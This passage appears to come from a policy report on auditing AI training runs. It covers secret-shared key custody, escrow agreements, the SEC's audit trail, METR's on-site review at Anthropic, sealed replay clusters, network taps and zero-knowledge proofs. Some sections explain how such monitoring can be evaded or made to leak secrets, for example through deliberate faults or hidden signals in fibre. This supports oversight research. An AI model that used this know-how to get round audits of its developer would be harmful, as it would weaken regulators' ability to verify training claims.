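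The method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two points leave infinitely many possible. A small example uses the numbers 0 to 16 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Let the secret be 9. The developer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and calculates

f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17)

Each holder gets the value of f at their own number:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
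|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The secret is f(0). For holders 1, 2 and 3, the algebra of parabolas gives a simple rule:

secret = 3 × (share 1) − 3 × (share 2) + (share 3) = 45 − 24 + 5 = 26, which leaves 9 after dividing by 17.

Holders 2, 3 and 4 use different multipliers, 6, −8 and 3, and get 48 − 40 + 18 = 26 again. If holders 1 and 2 try to recover the secret without a third holder, they know that it is 21 plus the third share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each choice gives a different secret. They have learned nothing about the secret, and more computing power wouldn't help. Real systems use the same method with numbers large enough for a 32-byte key.

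Say each share has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The holders lose the key only if at least three of them lose their shares, so if each share has a 5% chance of being lost, the result is the same as for the other risk. A single holder would face a 5% chance of each risk. Other thresholds lower one risk and raise the other.

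| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that the holders lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring every keyholder's share is an easy mistake to make, and it means that one lost share can make the records unreadable. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design these systems, could not count the votes in its election because one of three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, requiring all three gives a 14% chance that the votes can't be counted. Requiring any two, the rule the association said it would adopt, reduces that chance to 0.7%.

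All of these figures assume that the failures are independent, but often they won't be. If three holders store their shares with the same cloud company, one breach there exposes the key. The holders may also run the same key-management software, answer to the same courts, or work in a country whose intelligence service can compel all of them. A 1% chance of a single flaw that exposes every share would raise the chance of theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A drafter should therefore spend more effort on choosing dissimilar holders than on finding more of them.

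The key also exists in one piece when a machine splits it and again when a machine rebuilds it. Hardware security modules can do both, which at least keeps the whole key out of ordinary memory. The developer should split each segment's master key separately, because holders who rebuild a single key for the whole archive can decrypt all of it. Separate keys take little extra storage. For the 20 segments retained in the example run, each holder stores 20 shares for the text and 40 for the checkpoints, about 2 KB in total.

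Shared keys make erasure harder. The old master key is gone only when at least three of the five holders have destroyed their shares, and a holder can't prove that it kept no copy. If the developer keeps a further layer of encryption with its own key, it can erase a record without anyone's help, but it could also destroy evidence whenever it liked.

### Four ways to divide custody

The table assumes that decryption requires three of the five key holders, that all five are outside the developer, and that the developer has deleted its readable copies, which no encryption scheme can prove.

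| Arrangement | Who can read the records | Who can block an audit | Where a thief has to break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps records and keys | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer keeps records, others hold key shares | Any three holders, if the developer supplies the files | The developer, or any three holders | The developer and three holders |
| Escrow agent keeps encrypted records, others hold key shares | Any three holders, if the agent supplies the files | The agent, or any three holders | The agent and three holders |
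| Regulator keeps everything | The regulator's staff | The regulator | The regulator |

It is cheapest for a developer to keep everything itself, and for records in daily use this is the only practical arrangement. But a developer with something to hide can pretend to lose the key, which makes the records less reliable as evidence. A law can address this by treating a missing record as a failed audit, with the same penalty as the violation it might have revealed. That is harsh on an honest company that loses a key by accident. Sharing the keys makes such accidents much rarer, so an honest developer may want to do it even when nobody requires it.

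The developer shouldn't hold one of the five shares, because a thief who broke into its systems would then find both the ciphertext and one of the three shares needed to decrypt it. If the shares went to two public bodies, two private custodians chosen by the developer and a fifth holder acceptable to both sides, neither side would have three.

An escrow agent's encrypted copy adds far less risk than a readable one. If the chance of a breach over ten years is 18%, as in the earlier illustration, and the chance that the thief also gets three key shares is 0.12%, the chance of both is about 0.02%. A thief without the shares could still keep the ciphertext and wait for someone to break the cipher.

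### A regulator's database

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows what can happen to the fourth arrangement. It is a central record of orders for American shares and options that lets regulators follow an order from one market to another. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, required the exchanges to build it. Until now the exchanges and other self-regulating bodies have run it, but SEC staff can search it.

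The CAT always stored trades apart from customers' identities, but the SEC has still repeatedly cut the identity data it collects. In 2020 the SEC let brokers stop reporting social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. The CAT uses a code instead. The broker scrambles the social security number, and a separate part of the system scrambles the result again, so the broker never learns the final code. In 2025 the SEC made names, addresses and birth years optional for most American customers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued in January, removed those fields for all customers, including companies and foreigners, and approved the deletion of the data already collected.

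Regulators can still use the code to follow one customer's trades across many brokers, and they ask the broker when they want a name. The SEC concedes that this takes longer, that staff can no longer search by name or address, and that a foreigner with several identity documents may have several codes. The campaign group Better Markets objected that the change would make it harder to catch manipulators, but the SEC found that the delay generally doesn't hold up investigations significantly. The SEC also considered stronger encryption instead, but decided that it would cost a lot and "still not eliminate the serious risks". The exchanges expected the change to save them $7 million to $9 million a year.

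The number of people with access was a large part of the worry. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the system must support at least 3,000 users at once, including contractors. Encrypting the storage would not have prevented either of two other lapses at the SEC. In the first, described in the same article, an employee working from home opened a case file in a different SEC database without authority and let her adult son look at it while she left the room, and he posted a screenshot on X. The second appears in *Former Division of Enforcement attorney resigned while under investigation*, a summary from the agency's internal watchdog, SEC OIG. Over four years, an SEC lawyer sent more than 500 emails containing non-public information, including whistleblowers' identities, to and from a personal account.

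Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports another cost-saving change, approved in March. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same trading data directly to the SEC or a body it designates, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The American Securities Association, an industry group that has called the CAT a "honeypot", welcomed the plan. Comments are open until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and to store the synchronisation logs for at least three years. Anyone who wants reliably dated training logs could adopt the same rule.

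The SEC is moving towards full custody of a database from which it has first removed customers' names. A regulator of AI developers could similarly hold hashes, token counts and chip-hours, and leave the text and checkpoints with the developers. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer under audit is itself the suspect, and may have a strong motive to get rid of the records it holds. A broker usually has little reason to hide a customer's name, and other rules require it to keep the name anyway.

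### An agent in the middle

Companies have used escrow for software for decades. The supplier deposits a program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business or stops maintaining the program. The customer can then still have the program repaired.

Training records need a different kind of release. The software customer gets the code to keep and use, which is exactly what an AI developer fears. Release is also meant to be rare in software escrow, while an auditor may ask for records every year. The agreement for the example run should therefore make release narrow and routine:

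- The request comes from an auditor named in the statute or the contract, and lists the segments by number.
- The auditor drew those segments at random after the developer had committed to them, or gives written reasons for choosing them.
- The developer gets notice and a fixed time to object, say five working days, to a judge or another independent reviewer.
- If nobody objects, the holders must answer by a deadline. A holder that misses it twice loses its place.
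- The files and the rebuilt key go only to a secure examination site, never to the auditor's own computers.
- When the retention period ends, each holder destroys its shares and signs a statement saying so, unless a court has ordered otherwise.

Software escrow handles a developer's insolvency better than any other event. An insolvent developer stops paying for storage, its engineers leave, and the administrator looks for assets to sell, which can include personal data. In 2025 the bankrupt genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its business, including its customers' genetic data, to a non-profit led by one of its founders for $305 million. A buyer of the example run's archive would get only ciphertext, as long as the agreement forbids the holders to release keys to a buyer or an administrator except for an audit.

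Under American bankruptcy law, courts often won't enforce a contract term that takes effect merely because a company has gone bankrupt. Software escrow agreements get around this partly by also taking effect when the company fails to maintain the program. Bankruptcy law also gives software licensees some protection, but an auditor isn't a licensee. It would be safer for the statute itself to require the transfer of records when a developer can no longer keep them. Money should be a minor obstacle. At about $20 per terabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, the 20 retained segments cost about $55,000 a year, and the developer could prepay the full period.

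### Testing the deposit for junk

An escrow agent can't tell an encrypted checkpoint from 5.7 TB of random bytes. A hash of the ciphertext would show only that the deposited data had not changed. The Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, had a similar problem. It would encrypt telephone calls while two agencies each held half of every chip's key. Each call carried a field that identified the key for investigators to fetch, protected by a checksum with only 65,536 possible values. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try false fields until one passed the check. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but investigators couldn't use the field to find the key.

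The best time to prevent a developer from substituting other files for its training records is immediately after a replay, when the auditor's sealed cluster has just decrypted the segment, matched it to the developer's commitments and repeated the training. If the same cluster then encrypts the files with new keys and signs a hash of the ciphertext, the developer has no opportunity to swap them. The agent can check the delivery against the signed hash without reading the files.

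If the developer does the encrypting, someone has to decrypt the deposit and compare it with the commitments. Random sampling works badly because a developer could ruin exact replay of all 20 retained segments by spoiling one piece in each starting checkpoint. The checkpoints in those segments consist of about 655,000 pieces of 350 MB, so a sample of 300 pieces would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 20 spoiled ones. Checking every piece is practical, since 64 processor cores, each hashing 350 MB a second, can hash all 230 TB in about three hours. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a ciphertext holds a committed record without anyone decrypting it, but they take far more computation than the encryption, so for now they suit small logs better than checkpoints.

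The shares need testing too, or a developer could hand out five numbers that can't rebuild the key and later blame the holders. The machine that splits the key can try all ten combinations of three shares before sending them out, but the holders then have to trust the machine. Verifiable secret sharing instead lets each holder check its own share against values the developer publishes. A yearly drill in which three holders open a dummy record would also reveal lost shares while enough good ones remain to replace them.

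### Whether ciphertext should leave the site

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the most influential case against stored keys. In it, fifteen computer-security experts responded to American and British officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. They argued that such access would make systems more complex and so easier to attack, and that whoever held the keys would become an attractive target. They also argued that it would conflict with forward secrecy, the practice of discarding keys right after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages, and that it was unclear which governments would get access to a product sold worldwide.

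Much of this applies less strongly to training records. An auditor can wait for access, would announce it, and wants the files of only a few companies, whereas the police wanted fast, secret access to the communications of hundreds of millions of people. Forward secrecy is also irrelevant, because an archive is kept so that somebody can read it later. The argument about attractive targets still applies in full, particularly to an agent that serves several competing laboratories. So does the question about governments, because if an American developer uses a European key holder, each government may want a veto over the other's access.

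Cankaya goes further and rules out escrow of the files. In that design for agreements between rival states, confidential data does not leave the monitored site, "not even in encrypted form". A developer that can't produce a record matching a hash the other side challenges fails outright, so nobody needs to keep a copy elsewhere in case the developer destroys evidence.

For rival states this is probably right. Cankaya assumes that each side consists of a government acting together with all its domestic companies. Under that assumption the calculation for five holders no longer works, because three custodians in one country would act as one. Two rivals would have to find neutral holders and both believe that neither side could bribe, hack or threaten them. An opposing intelligence service could also spend decades trying to decrypt a copied ciphertext.

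A domestic regulator has more reason to want something held outside the developer's control. It may be able to fine a developer for a missing record, but a bankrupt company can't pay, and the public may still need to know what it trained. Courts and independent custodians are also easier to find within one legal system. Cankaya's rule concerns data, so a developer could follow it by keeping the ciphertext on site and still share out the keys, so that only the keyholders could open it.

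The developer of the example run could treat its records differently according to what a late break of the encryption would expose. It could send an escrow agent encrypted copies of its metric log and configuration files, which total a few hundred megabytes and would expose little of value. The 20 retained segments, with their personal data and checkpoints, would stay on site with the key shares held outside, and the statute would move the segments to the agent only if the developer failed. The developer has to keep the final model in usable form for as long as it serves customers, so outside key shares would protect only the model's backups.

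## Letting an auditor test the records without taking copies

The holders of a shared key should release it only to a secure examination site, so somebody has to design that site and decide what may leave it. If auditors keep copies of a segment, the developer has a second archive to worry about. Ideally the auditor would leave with only a short answer, such as "these 30 segments replay correctly". The four methods below range from letting people read files at a company desk, which is the one method developers already use, to cryptographic proofs of training, which nobody has yet produced for a large model.

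### Reviewers at a company desk

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but considers some information, including details of computing power and training, too commercially sensitive to publish. It therefore shows evaluators the information and has them publish their conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

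METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the evidence it needed was as sensitive as records of how much computing power a run used. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

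The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From one indicator in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have worked that out from the public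 report alone. A reviewer of training records could likewise compare the token count in the published summary with the one in the metric log.

The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently can't examine it.

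Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque expert judgment, and that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a good objection to redacted reviews of a subject as unsettled as the speed of AI research. It is weaker for training records, because a claim like "this run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations" is structured enough for an auditor to pass or fail with little interpretation, although outsiders still have to trust the auditor.

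A statute could improve on METR's terms with two fairly simple additions. The regulator could receive the full report while the public gets the redacted one, and the auditor could publish a salted hash of the full text so that a court or later regulator can detect any changes to it. The statute should keep METR's right to say which findings depend on redacted evidence, since readers otherwise can't tell a minor redaction from one that hides the basis for a finding.

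Reviewers can remember details that are redacted from their published reports. An 810 GB checkpoint is too large to memorise, but anyone who reads the incident notes can remember which fix rescued a failing run. Contracts can restrict where reviewers work next, but a breach would be hard to prove. Reviewers' own systems are also a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up charges on it, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses. If reviewers work only on the developer's machines, their own systems hold less for attackers to find.

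The exercise took about half a person-year of METR's time, plus Anthropic's staff time, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. Its main weakness as an audit of computing power is that reviewers rely on the company's own systems. If a developer had falsified its metric log during the run, a reviewer at a company desk would see only the false version. Interviews make the deception harder to sustain, because fifteen people would have to tell the same story, but testing the figures themselves requires a replay.

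### A sealed cluster that both sides trust

Much of the research on replaying training defers the question of confidentiality. Choi and colleagues assume the auditor can have the training data and weights and will keep them secure, and leave hiding both to future work. In Shavit's proposed sealed cluster, the auditor never handles the files.

For the weekly audits of the example run, the procedure might go like this:

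1. The two sides agree on the software, inspect the machines and disconnect them from every network.
2. The auditor names 30 segments. The developer loads the checkpoints, text and settings for each.
3. The cluster hashes every file and compares it with the hash the developer handed over during the run.
4. It replays each segment and measures how far the result is from the recorded checkpoint.
5. It prints a form with the segment number, the token count and "pass" or "fail". Both sides read the form before it leaves the room.
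6. The developer wipes the machines while the auditor watches.

The auditor can learn more than this if the developer agrees. Shavit lists other things that monitoring could establish, including whether the text contained code for exploiting security flaws, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, and how the model scores on tests the auditor chooses. But each extra answer reveals something about how the model was made. An auditor who may run any program could ask for the number of layers, then their width, then the share of mathematics in the data, and would have most of the recipe after a few dozen questions. Limiting the questions therefore matters as much as physically securing the room. The list of permitted questions and the format of the answers should be fixed in advance.

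Data-protection law also applies to text inside a sealed cluster. Running software over someone's medical history is processing personal data even if no human sees it, so the developer still needs a legal basis for the audit. But an audit inside the cluster is much easier to justify than sending the text to an auditor's office.

The replay accounts for most of the resources needed, about 3% of the example run's chips under the weekly schedule. Choi and colleagues estimate that their less demanding tests add as little as 1.3% of the original run's computation. Since the cluster uses ordinary machines, a regulator and a developer that agreed on the terms could probably set it up within months.

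Agreeing on the machines is the difficult part. Within one country, the two sides could buy them from a supplier that neither controls and have an accredited laboratory inspect them. If someone compromised the machines, a court could hold the culprit responsible. Rival states have no such court, and Cankaya collects reasons to think inspection could never satisfy them. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

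A developer could replay segments on its own chips inside a hardware enclave, and the auditor would only have to check a signature. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside, then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which the developer would have. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia's description of the feature on its H100 chips lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. In 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat several widely used enclaves and forge their attestations.

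A developer under audit owns its servers and has all the time it needs to take them apart, so enclaves give an auditor little assurance if the developer is dishonest. They are still useful as an extra layer of protection inside a guarded room.

### Taps on the cables

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own machine, so no machine can send anything out until the others have checked it. Network taps, which copy the light passing through a fibre-optic cable, also provide an outside record of what the developer's machines send one another during the run. Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which have no circuits where anything could be hidden.

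Cankaya's worked example covers one user's request to a finished model. A challenge to a training step of the example run, with taps on the cables between the machines, would go roughly as follows.

1. The taps copy the traffic and hash it in bundles, without working out what any of it means.
2. The hashes leave the site through a fibre that splits in two, so the developer receives exactly what the auditor receives. The developer recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
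3. The developer keeps the traffic, or keeps what it needs to regenerate it exactly, and writes a list of what each group of hashes covers, for example "step 700,000".
4. Some weeks later the auditor picks a group of hashes at random. Its request travels through a one-way link into a small isolated room inside the developer's data centre.
5. The developer supplies the matching traffic, the weights and the text, along with the details needed for an exact repeat: the type of chip, the software versions, the batch size and how the work was divided among chips.
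6. At least three machines, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party, each hash the files and re-run the step.
7. The machines compare their verdicts. If all of them agree, the answer leaves through another split fibre. If there is no problem, the answer may contain nothing but the hashes that the auditor asked about.

If the files match their hashes but the step doesn't reproduce, the two sides investigate. The cause could be a technical fault, a false description or a different calculation from the one the developer claimed. If the machines' results differ from each other, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate that too.

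Light in a fibre can carry hidden messages, so the design includes precautions against them. The taps don't send timestamps, because the last digits of a time could encode something, so each side records the arrival time itself. Before a signal leaves the site, the developer's equipment converts the light into electricity and back, which removes any faint hidden pattern. The equipment can also send the signal on at random intervals. The auditor's device receives a copy of what went out, so it can detect whether the developer changed the message.

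A machine simple enough to trust is far too slow to re-run a training step of a 405-billion-parameter model. Each side's trusted machine therefore sends the work to fast, untrusted commercial chips, but withholds the result the developer claimed so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

This arrangement can still leak information. The auditor's machine has to read the developer's secrets to check them, and although it can't send them out, the auditor can secretly program it to give a wrong verdict if, for example, the model has more than 100 layers. If the machines then disagree, nothing is released, but the auditor outside learns that the model has more than 100 layers, which is one bit of information. A third machine can help show whether the auditor's or the developer's machine was at fault, but a deliberate fault looks just like a genuine one. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree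 on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

That limit should be very low, because the auditor also learns something from which challenges fail. With 300 challenges and up to three faults, the number of possible patterns is

1 + 300 + 44,850 + 4,455,100 ≈ 4.5 million

which is enough to convey about 22 bits. An auditor could never extract an 810 GB checkpoint that way, but 22 bits can carry a learning rate to six digits. A 32-byte encryption key has 256 bits, so a dozen such audits could reveal one. The developer should therefore decrypt its files before they enter the room and keep the keys outside. Cankaya considers even a leak of a few bits potentially serious here, since the machines in the room handle weights, training data and customers' data.

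Arms control offers a partial precedent for this kind of inspection. Researchers built a system called CIVET to examine nuclear warheads without revealing their design. It analyses radiation measurements with software that both sides helped to write, on simple hardware that both can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. However, a warhead check is far simpler than a training step and doesn't have to be repeated millions of times.

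Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready for installation in weeks or months, but no one has built the whole system. One missing component is a device with fixed circuits that strips hidden messages out of network traffic. The best existing version runs on a reprogrammable switch, which a hostile state could tamper with more easily. The design also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop either side from replacing a tap or sending data out by radio or through the power lines.

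Training is harder to monitor than the use of a finished model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' requests on its own, and taps at its edge record mostly text and files. Training spreads each step across the whole cluster. Taps around the entire cluster miss what happens inside it. Taps on the cables between machines, as in the steps above, would probably have to record a random sample because those cables carry so much data. For now, the design is better suited to checking how a state uses its models than how it trained them.

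### Proving a training step without showing it

With a zero-knowledge proof, no machine of the auditor's has to read the secrets at all. The proof convinces the auditor that the developer has data meeting some condition, and reveals nothing else about the data. In symbols, the developer proves that it knows a secret w such that

C(x, w) = y

For a training step, x is the set of hashes the developer published during the run, and w contains the weights, the text and the intermediate results. The program C checks w against the hashes and then checks the arithmetic, and y is its answer, "valid". The auditor sees x, y and the proof. Deliberate faults are no longer a problem, because the auditor has no machine inside the room that could produce them.

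Until recently, this seemed to require too much computation to be practical for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proofs would make training take about 500,000 times as much computation and would also reveal the model's architecture. At that rate, the example run would take about 92,000 years on the same chips instead of 67 days. The older systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips constantly round their results, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the model.

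The same researchers propose a way to avoid most of this work. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer re-runs it on its own chips and feeds the intermediate results into the proof program as secret inputs. The program checks each result against the published hashes, then checks the arithmetic at random places. For instance, it can multiply one row of a table by one column of another, using the chip's rounding rules, and compare the product with the recorded number. As with replayed segments, random checks can miss a small falsification.

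The proposal still needs an independent way to observe network traffic, ideally taps that the auditor owns. Network cards that sign what they observe would be quicker to introduce because they could go into existing clusters, but they protect less well against an attacker who tampers with their software or supply chain.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's overhead at roughly 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of that would go to making the training exactly repeatable, and most of the rest to hashing. They expect a deployable prototype in about 36 months, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for chips designed specifically for verification.

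The 500,000-fold estimate was for proving the training, while the 2% to 10% covers only what the developer does during the run, not the proofs. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that proofs have become 100,000 times cheaper. The researchers separately estimate that 500 to 1,000 random checks would cost $7 million to $14 million, or $14,000 for each step checked. Proving all 1.15 million steps of the example run at that price would cost about $16 billion, or 160 times as much as the run. On these figures, better proofs reduce the cost about 3,000-fold, and checking only a sample reduces it another 1,000- to 2,000-fold.

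The proposal covers the main phase of training for dense models like the one in the example run. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It also leaves out runs spread over several data centres and the traffic between chips inside one server. The researchers say all of these could be added without a new design, and argue that the main phase has to come first because every later version of a model is built on it. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier, so a prototype delivered on schedule in 2029 might cover few of the new models a regulator needs to check.

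Proofs about finished models have advanced faster than this timetable might suggest. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues noted that existing systems handled models of at most about 13 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the provider had already committed to. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

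FlashProve doesn't prove anything about training, which also involves calculating corrections and updating the weights. But if somebody achieved the same overhead for training, proving 300 random steps of the example run would take only about 2% of the run's computation.

In the meantime, proofs of this kind can link an audited record to the product people use. An auditor who has replayed the end of a run knows the hash of the final checkpoint, but not whether the developer is serving that model. The report *AViD Workshop 2026* judged that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

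### Choosing a method

| Method | What the auditor learns | What can still leak | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on site, with redaction | Whatever the developer's files and staff can tell them | Anything they remember or write down | About half a person-year for METR | In use |
| Sealed cluster that both sides trust | Whether the records match their hashes and replay correctly | The agreed answers, or everything if somebody has tampered with the machines | About 3% of the example run's chips for weekly audits | Possible with existing machines |
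| Network taps and at least three machines | The same, with an outside witness to the run | About one bit for each deliberate fault, and somewhat more from their pattern | Target of under 10% of the monitored hardware | A design with important parts unbuilt |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the sampled steps were correct | Only what the proved statement implies | 2–10% of training, plus the proofs | Prototype for dense models around 2029 |

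A domestic regulator should combine on-site reviewers with a sealed cluster. The reviewers can read incident notes, question engineers and notice which parts of the run look odd, which a replay can't do. The cluster can then test those parts and a random sample, so that nobody has to take the developer's word for the figures. Both are available now, and licences, fines and courts can help control the main risk, which is that an auditor leaks. The auditor that Illinois requires from 2028 could work this way if the developer agreed, though the statute would be stronger if it required this approach. Waiting for cryptographic proofs would mean several more years of unverified totals.

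Rival states can't rely on each other's courts, and an inspector may be a spy who memorizes what they see. For these states, the taps and separately trusted machines are the best option in theory, with zero-knowledge proofs replacing the machines once they work for the models those states train. Neither approach is ready, so two governments that wanted an agreement next year would have to start by counting chips and accounting for their hours of use, and accept that careful cheating might go undetected.
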